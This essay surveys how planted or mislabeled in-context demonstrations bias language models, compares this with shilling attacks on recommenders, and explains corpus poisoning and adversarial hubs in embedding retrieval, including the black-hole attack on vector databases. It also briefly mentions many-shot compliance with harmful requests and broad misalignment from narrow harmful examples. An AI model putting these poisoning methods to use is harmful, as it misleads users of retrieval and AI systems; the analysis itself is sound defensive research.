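In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four example verdicts in the judge's prompt. With three "Yes" verdicts and one "No", the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset and 83.0% on another, compared with 56.5% and 63.5% for human annotators. With three "No" verdicts and one "Yes", its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate.

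They explain this by saying that the judge already leans toward "Yes", so a majority of "No" examples first has to cancel that lean. This may be right, but they didn't record the scores that would show it. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four comparisons, which doesn't suggest much of a lean toward "Yes". They also had only one set of examples for each direction, and the set with extra "Yes" verdicts contained a different mix of question types. The jump of 20 to 30 points is hard to dismiss, but more tests are needed to confirm that there is no matching drop.

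Balancing the labels doesn't always help either. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes. With eight balanced demonstrations in alternating order, Llama-3-8B gave the same label to at least 80% of inputs for 13 of the 18 pairs they could score, and Qwen3.5-9B did so for 7 of 20. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time. A model that does this still scores 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from one that guesses.

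These results also change the account of common token bias, because a model's initial preference for a word predicts collapse toward that word better than the word's frequency does. In 33 of 45 cases of collapse, the predicted word was the one the model had already favored without demonstrations. In the 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, the model collapsed to the more common word only seven times. An attacker would find it easier to push a model toward a label it already favors, and might fail entirely with the opposite label.

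### The order of demonstrations in newer models

Recency bias persists in some recent models. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) compared prompts with one kind of demonstration at the start or at the end, and found that the end position had more influence. The spread was 35% in Gemma-4-31B, about 19% in Llama-3.1-8B and 13% in OLMo-3.1-32B. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested the detection of illicit promotions and found that the false-alarm rate depended on which label came last, but that reordering mattered much less as the number of demonstrations grew.

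Other results show the opposite pattern. Guo and Yuan gave Llama-3-8B demonstrations with alternating "true" and "false" labels, starting with "true". An odd number of demonstrations includes one more "true" than "false" and ends with "true", so both majority label bias and recency bias predict more "true" answers than with an even number. However, the model answered "true" only 28–44% of the time with odd numbers, compared with 79–91% with even numbers from ten upward.

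Gao and Gao describe parts of a mechanism that could produce either result. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that read labels favor later positions, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and the last. The heads that suppress the latest label counteract this. With twelve demonstrations, the two effects roughly cancel on average, but reordering the demonstrations still changed the answer's margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. An attacker who can test different orders on a particular prompt may therefore gain something even if the model has no recency bias on average.

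### Adding up the attention

Yu and Ananiadou attribute majority label bias to the way attention weights add up. Each demonstration gets its own weight, and a label's influence depends on the total weight of the demonstrations that carry it. Several mediocre matches to the query with the same label can therefore outweigh one good match with a different label.

Suppose a prompt has five demonstrations. One carries the correct label for the query, and a head gives it a score of 2. The other four carry the wrong label and score 1 each. They may be perfectly honest examples of another class. A retriever that returns only the best match picks the correct demonstration. Under softmax, the wrong label's share of the weight is

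4e¹ / (4e¹ + e²) = 10.87 / 18.26 = 59.5%

The best match gets 40.5% and each of the others gets 14.9%. The wrong label would get 42.4% with two wrong demonstrations and 52.5% with three, so it needs three for a majority.

The two systems need not differ as much as the comparison with top-1 retrieval suggests. A retriever that returns all five entries and counts their labels equally would give the wrong label 80%. Softmax gives it a share between those from top-1 retrieval and equal counting, depending on how sharply the head separates good matches from bad ones. If the correct demonstration scored 2 points higher than the others instead of 1, the wrong label's share would fall to 35.1%. Gao and Gao report that a single reading head in Qwen3-4B typically favors the matching class by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats. At 0.3, four wrong demonstrations would get about 75% of the weight on labels.

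To test their account, Yu and Ananiadou took prompts with two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" demonstrations and removed the last "foo". In both Llama-7B and GPT-J, total attention to "foo" fell in the heads that promote it, and attention to "bar" rose in the heads that promote "bar". These results fit the account but are weak evidence for it, because removing one term from a softmax almost always lowers its group's total weight.

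To correct the bias, they amplified the signal from the rarer label, then measured how much accuracy changed when a prompt lacked one demonstration. The change shrank by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J, or about 22% on average, though it grew on one of GPT-J's five datasets. Unequal attention thus seems to cause part of the bias. Most of the bias remained, but a stronger correction might have removed more.

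They attribute recency bias to positional terms, the information about word order in a head's queries and keys. When they moved the two "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning, attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. When they removed the positional term from the heads, attention shifted from nearby demonstrations to distant ones, as they expected. Across four orderings, removing the term reduced the variation in attention by almost 40% in both models, but reduced the variation in accuracy by only 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J. They attribute some of the remaining order effect to earlier layers, which they did not change.

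### Popularity learned in training and counts within a prompt

The easy prediction from popularity bias, that frequency matters in a prompt, is correct. But the two effects arise at different times. An item becomes popular over many training updates, and the advantage stays in its stored vector for every later user, whereas the effect of four wrong labels arises within one prompt and ends with it.

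The effects also grow differently. In Atamaniuk's mechanism, with steps of equal size, the length of an item's vector grows roughly with the square root of its number of updates and has no upper limit. A label's share of attention, by contrast, rises quickly with the first few copies and then levels off below 100%.

The defenses don't match either. Normalizing item vectors removes the advantage of longer ones, but it leaves all four wrong labels in the prompt. The five-demonstration example works just as well when every key has the same length, because the angles alone can make the scores differ.

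Common token bias resembles popularity bias more closely than majority label bias does. Like popularity bias, it is a preference that a model learns in training and applies to every request. The match is still loose, since Guo and Yuan found that word frequency was no better than chance at predicting which label the model would favor.

The summed-attention account makes a more useful prediction than popularity bias because it specifies how much the answer should shift, but it treats labels symmetrically. If all demonstrations score the same, three "Yes" examples out of four should shift the answer toward "Yes" as much as three "No" examples shift it toward "No". Ahmad and colleagues saw a large shift in one direction and almost none in the other. Counting labels therefore gives a reasonable first guess about an attack's effect, but the model's starting preference for each label can overturn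 it.

### Position in a ranked list and position in a prompt

Position bias, as Virani and colleagues define it, comes from the order in which a recommender system displays items. People are more likely to see and click on the first few results, so a model trained on those clicks can overestimate the relevance of items shown near the top.

Recency bias resembles position bias if the language model is treated as the user, as in Contal and McGoldrick's description of demonstration retrieval. In both cases, the influence of the same material depends on where it appears. But position bias usually favors the top of a list, while recency bias usually favors the end of a prompt. More importantly, a user's clicks can become training data and change later rankings, while reading a prompt does not change the model's weights. Moving a demonstration also changes its key, whereas moving an item up a list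 does not change its stored vector.

Position effects on other kinds of material don't establish how a model will treat demonstrations. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed one useful document at different points among 20. In English, the largest accuracy gap between positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. They also moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions. With five examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

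Bigger models may well be steadier, but Li and colleagues varied the positions of documents and answer options, not demonstrations. Adding five examples increased DeepSeek-V3.2's gap between answer positions from 1.6 points to 10.1, so examples can enlarge a small position bias.

When a system turns a ranking into a prompt, a demonstration's rank can determine its position in the prompt. If the system puts the highest-ranked demonstration last, right before the query, an attacker who wins the ranking also gets the position that a model with recency bias favors. If the system puts that demonstration first, such a model gives it less weight.

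## Shilling and planted demonstrations

An attacker who wants to promote a product usually can't edit a recommender's rankings, but can often open accounts and rate items. In a shilling attack, the attacker creates fake users whose ratings raise or lower an item's recommendations. Planting mislabeled demonstrations in a prompt looks like much the same attack. Researchers have been measuring shilling since the early 2000s, and their results give fairly definite expectations about how many planted entries an attacker needs and what they should contain.

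### The parts of a fake profile

Most early work concerns collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from other people's. The user-based version finds the users whose past ratings correlate best with that person's and averages their ratings of an item. A fake user therefore has to resemble real users before its ratings can affect their predictions.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 1. Alice has rated four books, and Eve, an author, wants the system to recommend her book to Alice.

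| Profile | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| Closest real user | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Eve's fake user | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the system uses only the closest neighbor, its prediction for Eve's book jumps from 0 to 1. Using three neighbors doesn't help, because Eve has also copied the closest real user's profile, so two of the three are fake.

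A fake profile has up to three parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. The attacker chooses selected items to make the profile resemble certain users or to link the target to certain products. Filler items make up the rest. The standard attacks differ in how they fill in the last two parts, and so in what the attacker must know.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
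|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings | That overall average |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average for every item used |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, rated at the maximum | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favorites of one group, rated at the maximum | Often the minimum rating | What that group likes |

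The average attack needs each item's average rating, which many sites publish. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) found in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the attack works just as well against user-based systems with averages for only a small subset of items. They also found that the bandwagon attack, which needs no data from the system, is about as effective against user-based systems.

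Newer attacks compute the fake ratings with an optimizer instead of following a rule. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has the model and all its training data, a grey-box attacker has part of the data, and a black-box attacker sees only what the system recommends to accounts under the attacker's control.

### What fake profiles achieve

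Researchers usually report two measures of an attack's effect. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over users and target items. Hit ratio is the share of users whose top N recommendations include the target. An attack can produce a large prediction shift without raising the hit ratio, since a film whose predicted rating rises from 2 to 3 stars may still rank too low to be recommended.

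Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ran the classic experiment on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They tried to raise the predicted ratings of 22 films at once by adding 25 to 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film. They attacked a user-based system and an item-based one, which compares items by their ratings and predicts a person's rating of an item from their ratings of similar items. The table shows the prediction shift in stars on a five-point scale.

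| System | Attack | 25 fake users | 100 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.47 |

In the user-based system, 25 average profiles achieved almost 80% of the shift that 100 did, though they made up only a third of a percent of all users. Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40, rather than measuring hit ratio. With 100 average profiles, the mean count rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 in the user-based system, but only from 0.24 to about 0.5 in the item-based system.

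When Lam and Riedl repeated some tests with 500 neighbors instead of 20, the system was slightly easier to attack. Some attacks backfired. In the item-based system, random profiles that gave the films the lowest rating made them appear more often, and Lam and Riedl weren't sure why.

The item-based system's resistance depended on the attack. Each fake user contributes only one rating to any item's record, so Eve has to change which items the system treats as similar. Mobasher and colleagues did this with the segment attack, in which fake users give top ratings to both the target and well-known horror films such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The attack worked well on people who had rated at least three of five such films highly, and much less well on everyone else.

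Later attacks need far fewer profiles. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) presents an attack that uses one fake user and reports tests on seven recommenders and three datasets of 1,208 to 2,928 users. In 16 of the 21 combinations, its hit ratio was more than half that of the best rival attack using 50 fake users. Its top-50 hit ratio ranged from 0.7% to 63.6%, depending on the recommender and dataset.

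Those hit ratios are hard to interpret because Huang and Li don't report the same items' hit ratios before the attack. With a single random profile, the hit ratio on one dataset was 30% for one recommender and zero for several others. I suspect the first recommender was already showing the target items to many people. The gap between the new attack's hit ratio and the random one's is better evidence of the attack's effect than either number alone.

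Fake reviews on real sites seem to shift predictions less than simulated ones do. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, removed suspected spammers from Amazon and Yelp data and compared predictions with and without them. The predictions shifted by 0.05 to 0.15, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in simulations. Real spammers presumably promote many different products, whereas simulated ones all promote the same few, so the comparison is better evidence about typical spam than about a determined attacker.

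### Why some algorithms resist manipulation

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that one class of algorithms, which they call linear, limits the average damage from any set of fake profiles. An algorithm is linear if the model it learns from two sets of data together is a weighted average of the models it would learn from each set separately. If manipulators supply a fraction r of the profiles and the person receiving recommendations has rated n products, then

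average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fake data. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The bound holds because the system mixes the honest model P with the manipulated model Q. The mixture, (1 − r)P + rQ, gives any sequence of ratings at least (1 − r) times the probability that P gives it. The total distortion over the sequence therefore can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), and dividing by n bounds the average. Each rating the person supplies is evidence about which model describes them, so Q loses weight in later predictions when it predicts badly.

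Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time and a tenth of the profiles are fake. Yan and Van Roy calculate that its average accuracy stays at or above 75% if each person rates 21 products first. By the same formula, each person would need to rate about 139 products if half the profiles were fake.

Nearest-neighbor methods have no such guarantee. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, manipulators copy every honest profile and fill in its blanks with wrong ratings. The fake profiles match a person's ratings as well as the honest ones do, no matter how many products the person rates, and every second prediction stays wrong by a third of the scale. In a test on Netflix ratings with 10%, 30% and 50% fake profiles, a linear and a nearly linear method stayed within the bound, while a nearest-neighbor method far exceeded it.

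However, the guarantee covers the average over products, and a shiller usually cares about one product. A fake profile whose ratings look honest on every product except the target loses little weight as the person rates other products, and its whole effect can fall on the target.

The linear method in the Netflix test resembles attention. It weights each stored profile by the exponential of its negative distance from the person's ratings, then divides by the total, which is a softmax apart from some constants. So softmax weighting doesn't by itself make a system easy to manipulate. The method resists manipulation because the person keeps supplying ratings, each of which can widen the gap between good and bad matches. But a user who sends a language model a single query doesn't supply correct answers that would expose the planted demonstrations.

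### From fake profiles to planted demonstrations

In a planted demonstration, the wrong label corresponds to the target rating, and the plausible text around it corresponds to the filler. Text written to resemble particular queries corresponds to the selected items. An attacker could imitate the most common queries, as in a bandwagon attack, or one group's queries, as in a segment attack. With only two labels, push and nuke attacks are the same, because promoting "negative" also demotes "positive".

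User-based filtering gives the closest match because it has counterparts to both stages. It first selects the nearest profiles, much as a retriever selects demonstrations, and then combines their ratings:

prediction = person's average + Σ wᵥ(rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |wᵥ|

Here wᵥ is neighbor v's correlation with the person, rᵥ is the neighbor's rating of the item, and r̄ᵥ is the neighbor's average rating. An attention head also adds up values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

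In a recommender, however, a correlation can't exceed 1, so Eve's perfect copy of Alice gets hardly more weight than the real user whose correlation with Alice is 0.97. Once fake profiles are in the neighborhood, the attacker can gain more influence only by adding more of them. Softmax doesn't limit the weight of a single demonstration in this way. Shilling results are therefore a better guide to attacks that rely on the number of planted demonstrations than to attacks that rely on one unusually strong match.

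The filler probably matters most at the selection stage. Gao and Gao's results suggest that almost any sentence of the right class may work at the reading stage.

### How much damage wrong labels do

Experiments with wrong labels vary either the share of demonstrations that are wrong or the number of demonstrations when all of them are wrong. These experiments test only the reading stage, because the researchers put the demonstrations in the prompt themselves.

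Early results suggested that attackers would gain little from mislabeled demonstrations. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that performance depended little on the share of correct labels, and that demonstrations with only incorrect labels still beat no demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, regardless of the number of examples. One explanation is task recognition, since wrong labels still show the model the possible answers.

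Wrong labels did more damage in later tests. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested GPT-J with up to 40 demonstrations in which each class always had the same wrong label. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels tended to widen as the number of demonstrations grew. On tasks with more than two labels, the model's tendency to choose the wrong label it had been shown doubled by 40 demonstrations, so it was following the false pattern and not just becoming less accurate. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that flipped labels usually hurt LLaMa and Falcon models significantly at the largest context sizes.

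Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations. The last column gives the share of answers that followed the flipped labels.

| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
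| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

One flipped demonstration lowered scores on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meanings of labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But an answer counts toward that rate only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so the rate would be zero for any model.

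On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, which fits Gao and Gao's finding that swapped demonstrations and ordinary word meanings have nearly equal influence. On news topics, 35% of answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one. The attack worked well there for producing wrong answers, but it produced the particular wrong answer an attacker wanted only about a fifth of the time. On QQP, the model still did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, as in the 2022 study.

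The simplest softmax account doesn't easily explain why the effect grows with the number of demonstrations. If every demonstration is wrong, wrong labels get all the attention that goes to labels, whether there is one demonstration or forty. The growth makes more sense if demonstrations also compete with the rest of the prompt for attention, as in Gao and Gao's fuller formula. These experiments didn't measure attention, so this is only a possible explanation.

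### Model size and the last honest label

Larger models have often been easier to mislead this way. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) varied the share of flipped labels and found that, in many model families, accuracy fell for large models but not for small ones. The pattern was clearest in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following models. On one dataset, SUBJ, models of every size followed the flipped labels, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

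Small models can be vulnerable on other tasks too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Mamba2 has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state, so the weakness doesn't require anything like two towers, even if attention produces it in ordinary language models.

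*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) always used eight demonstrations and varied how many had the label "cat". The test items were descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B answered 86% of them correctly when the labels were balanced, 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and none with eight "cat" labels. This overlaps with majority label bias, but the sudden drop when the last "dog" label is replaced is new.

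The recommender results give no reason to expect that drop. In Lam and Riedl's user-based system, the first 25 fake users caused most of the effect and later ones added little, whereas here changing the last label removed everything that remained. Softmax can partly explain this. If all eight labels score equally, "cat" beats "dog" by seven to one while a single "dog" label remains. Without that label, the demonstrations give "dog" no direct support.

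Liu also used five nonsense labels, such as "vex" and "orb", in place of "cat" and "dog". Four models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". The labels in a prompt work somewhat like a recommender's catalog, since the model is unlikely to give an answer that isn't listed. An attacker who can replace every demonstration can remove the right answer from the list, while a shiller normally can't remove items from a catalog.

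Llama-3.2-1B scored only 51% with balanced labels, and its results varied widely between runs, so its fall to zero is harder to interpret than Qwen3-8B's. Liu mainly tested base models, which have no instruction tuning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its normal chat format, the gap was 18 points.

Liu also found that in Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favored the right answer almost every time, even with misleading labels, but later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, copying the output of three attention layers from a prompt with correct labels restored 98% of the lost probability. This shows that attention carried the effect in that model, but not that it worked by matching the query to similar demonstrations.

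*From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025) provides almost no evidence about whether its attack works on a real model because, as the paper states, a placeholder function simulated the predictions. It reports that altering the wording of example tweets about a respiratory virus flipped 67% of sentiment labels, but two independent random guesses among three labels also differ 67% of the time. Accuracy was 33.4% before the attack and 36.9% after it, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

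The number of examples matters beyond classification too: a model's compliance with harmful requests can rise as its prompt contains more examples of compliance.

### Few slots and no user accounts

The user-based system bases each prediction on only 20 neighbors, so it is fairer to compare a prompt's demonstrations with those neighbors than with the much larger set of all users. Comparing them with all users exaggerates the difference, since Lam and Riedl's 100 fake users were 1.3% of that set, while one planted demonstration among eight is 12.5%. In both cases, the important question is how a small share of the stored data becomes a large share of what the system uses.

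Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the 10,000 entries in a demonstration pool. If the system picks eight at random, a prompt has about an 8% chance of containing at least one planted entry. If it picks by similarity to the query, planted entries that closely resemble the target queries could fill most of the eight places for those queries and might never appear for others.

Recommenders show similar variation between users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, note that a fifth fake profile may change one user's recommendations a great deal and another's hardly at all. They suggest assigning more fake profiles to the users on whom extra ones have the most effect. The equivalent for a pool would be to concentrate planted entries on queries with few good matches among the genuine entries.

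Prompts also lack user accounts. A shiller needs many accounts, and Mobasher and colleagues note that sites can limit how fast people build profiles. Detectors of fake profiles examine each account's rating history. A demonstration has one label and no history, and someone who can write to the prompt can add several without posing as several people. A demonstration pool can record who contributed each entry, but the model doesn't receive that record if the system passes it only the text.

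### Effects on unrelated questions

Shilling is also a poor guide to how far the damage can spread. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples from a narrow subject, placed in a prompt, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This broad misalignment happens without any change to the model's weights.

Similarity matching instead predicts that a bad example about one subject will match questions about that subject and have little influence elsewhere. In recommender systems, Mobasher and colleagues' segment attack affected horror fans much more than other users because the fake profiles resembled theirs.

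Softmax always distributes all its weight, so even poor matches get some when nothing better is available. That would explain why the model attends to the examples, but not what information it uses from them. Copying the answer to an unrelated question would usually produce nonsense, not a harmful answer that fits the new question. The model must be using something more general, such as the kind of adviser the examples portray.

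The function vectors described earlier are a better candidate because they also work on new inputs, though nobody has shown that they cause this effect. If matching is responsible, the harm should fade as questions move further from the subject of the examples, whereas a general change in the task could affect distant questions almost as much as close ones.

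## Hubs and poisoned passages in embedding space

Most shilling attacks need many fake profiles, but in systems that compare embeddings, a single well-placed entry can be close to a very large number of queries. Research on this weakness covers the retrieval of documents, images and stored vectors, which is the general form of the selection stage.

### Counting how often an item comes up

The k-occurrence count of an item x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of queries that have x among their k nearest items. Q queries have Qk nearest-item places in total, so the average count over n items is always Qk/n. The embeddings only affect how evenly the items share those places.

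Suppose five queries each retrieve two of five items, so that each item is retrieved twice on average. If item E is retrieved by all five queries, A by two, and B, C and D by one each, then E is a hub. Unlike a popular item in a recommender, E needs no clicks or ratings, only a favorable position in the embedding space.

Hubs occur without any attacker. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found them in four systems that search for videos by text description, where a few videos came up extremely often and others never did. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) credits Radovanović and colleagues with showing in 2010 that hubs appear in many kinds of data, and lists recommendation among the tasks they harm.

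*A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching* (2019) counted how often each item ranked first for a query on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photos. With 25,000 queries and 25,000 items, each item ranked first once on average, but 79.2% never ranked first and one did so for 51 queries. The 79.2% may not mean much, because MS-COCO's usual test set has 5,000 photos with five captions each. If the 25,000 items were those photos repeated five times, a perfect system that always picked the first copy would never rank the other 80% first.

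### Why embedding spaces have hubs

If ten points lie on a line at 1, 2 and so on up to 10, an eleventh point in the middle, at 5.5, is the nearest neighbor of only two of them, 5 and 6, because the others all have something closer. If each of the ten points instead has its own dimension, so that the first is (1, 0, 0, ...), the second is (0, 1, 0, ...), and so on, any two of them are about 1.41 apart. The point in the middle, with 0.1 in every coordinate, is only about 0.95 from each, so it is the nearest neighbor of all ten, and its N₁ is 10 instead of 2.

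The middle point matches each of the ten points only weakly, with a cosine similarity of 0.32, but those points have a similarity of zero with one another.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for normally distributed vectors. If V is the total variance over all dimensions, the squared distance from a vector to the center is about V, and the squared distance between two vectors is about 2V, because both deviate from the center. With few dimensions, distances vary so much that some neighbor is often closer than the center by chance. As dimensions are added, the variations average out and this becomes rare. The number of dimensions needed for the center to be the nearest neighbor grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors. In the paper's simulations, the center was almost never the nearest neighbor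 in 10 dimensions but usually was in 100 or more.

They also found that real collections have almost no vectors near the center, the best position for a hub. This would explain why natural hubs are weaker than planted ones.

The directions of the vectors also matter because, as *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) notes, sentence embeddings occupy a narrow cone. For vectors of length 1, an item's average cosine with all queries equals its dot product with the average query vector. In a cone, that average vector is far from zero, so an item that points toward it gets a higher score from nearly every query. If queries were spread evenly in all directions, the average would be close to zero and no item would have a general advantage.

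Unevenness can also make hubs less likely. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, the space behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, and points near the center lose their advantage in being nearest neighbors to many other points.

### Passages for questions the attacker has not seen

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, set out to make a few passages that a retriever would return for a wide range of questions. Adding crafted texts to a collection in this way is called corpus poisoning. Their objective was to find a text a whose embedding E(a) has the highest average similarity to a sample of queries:

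(1/|Q|) Σ q · E(a) = q̄ · E(a)

Here q̄ is the average query vector. The two sides are equal because the dot product is linear, so an attacker who wants a passage to match every query a little is aiming it in one direction, that of q̄. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped the queries and aimed one passage at each group. They used a copy of the encoder to guide the wording changes, and the finished passages were gibberish.

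Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the share of Natural Questions test questions for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top 20, competing with about 2.7 million real passages. It lists the original result first and the reproduced result second.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
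|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained on search data | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

The results mostly agree. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect that the original 0.5% is a misprint, but their figures in that row are also much higher than the original ones for 10 and 50 passages, which one misprint wouldn't explain. More importantly, retrievers differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. A single passage was enough against Contriever, while Zhong and colleagues needed 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the collection, to fool every retriever on at least half of the questions.

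The passages worked on new subjects but almost never on other encoders, so an attacker needs a copy of the target encoder more than a list of the target questions. Fifty passages made for Contriever with Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. The success rate was below 0.5% on a closely related encoder, and zero on other encoder families and on BM25, which counts overlapping words.

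Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas then dropped the list of questions and aimed at the average of the stored passages instead. Against Contriever, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection still reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries on two datasets. In one of those datasets, which has 8,674 texts, that is about one passage. The same attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

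Contriever's weakness may have as much to do with vector length as with position. All of these retrievers rank by dot product, and the vectors of poisoned passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal ones. For Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. If length is the main cause, ranking by cosine should stop most of the attack on Contriever. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas compared lengths for only these two retrievers and didn't test cosine ranking.

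### One image for 21,000 captions

An attacker can change an image more precisely than a text, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used this precision to turn ordinary images into hubs. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions from MS-COCO and slightly altered an image until its embedding was close to that average. Then they added the image to a gallery of 5,000 photos and searched it with 25,000 captions.

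With an encoder called ImageBind, the planted image ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions over 100 repetitions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, and the average photo for 5. The share of captions whose correct photo ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the correct photo in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub fills just one of the ten places. The attack would therefore make a system that shows a single result nearly useless, but would barely change one that shows ten, apart from putting an odd image at the top.

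The planted image outranks the correct images because images and texts occupy different parts of the shared space. The cosine between a photo and its own caption averages only 0.311. The planted image averaged 0.392 with the captions, so it typically matched an unrelated caption better than the right photo did. A vector placed exactly at the captions' center would have averaged 0.454, so having to use a real image lowers the attacker's average by about 0.06.

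When the queries were images too, this advantage mostly disappeared. In a gallery of 200 bird photos, planted hubs ranked first for only 4.1% of queries with one encoder, less than twice as often as the strongest natural hub, though they still reached the top ten for 90.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images cluster closely enough for a genuine match to be nearer to the query than the center is.

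### Universal and concept-specific hubs

The image in the main test was a universal hub, meant to come up for every query. Zhang and colleagues also made concept-specific hubs, meant to come up only for queries about a chosen subject. They defined the subject by a word in the caption or by a cluster of captions with similar embeddings.

| Hub | Ranked first for target captions | Ranked first for other captions |
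|---|---|---|
| Based on a word | 28.6% | 0.2% |
| Based on a cluster | 100% | 8.6% |

Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average isn't close to all of them. Captions in one cluster are close together by definition, which makes them an easier target. But the cluster hubs were fairly conspicuous, because they also ranked first for 8.6% of the other captions. That is about 2,000 unrelated searches, about twenty times as many as for the strongest natural hub.

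A universal hub has an unusually high k-occurrence count, which hub scanners such as *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) look for. A concept-specific hub may not stand out if few of the scanner's test queries concern its subject. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting scores for hubness stopped their universal hubs but not the cluster-based ones.

### Why many local centers beat one global center

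Li, Zhou and colleagues call their method the black-hole attack. The attacker needs no queries, and takes some or all of the vectors in a database, divides them into clusters, and inserts new vectors close to the center of each cluster. The attacker can attach any harmful text to these new vectors.

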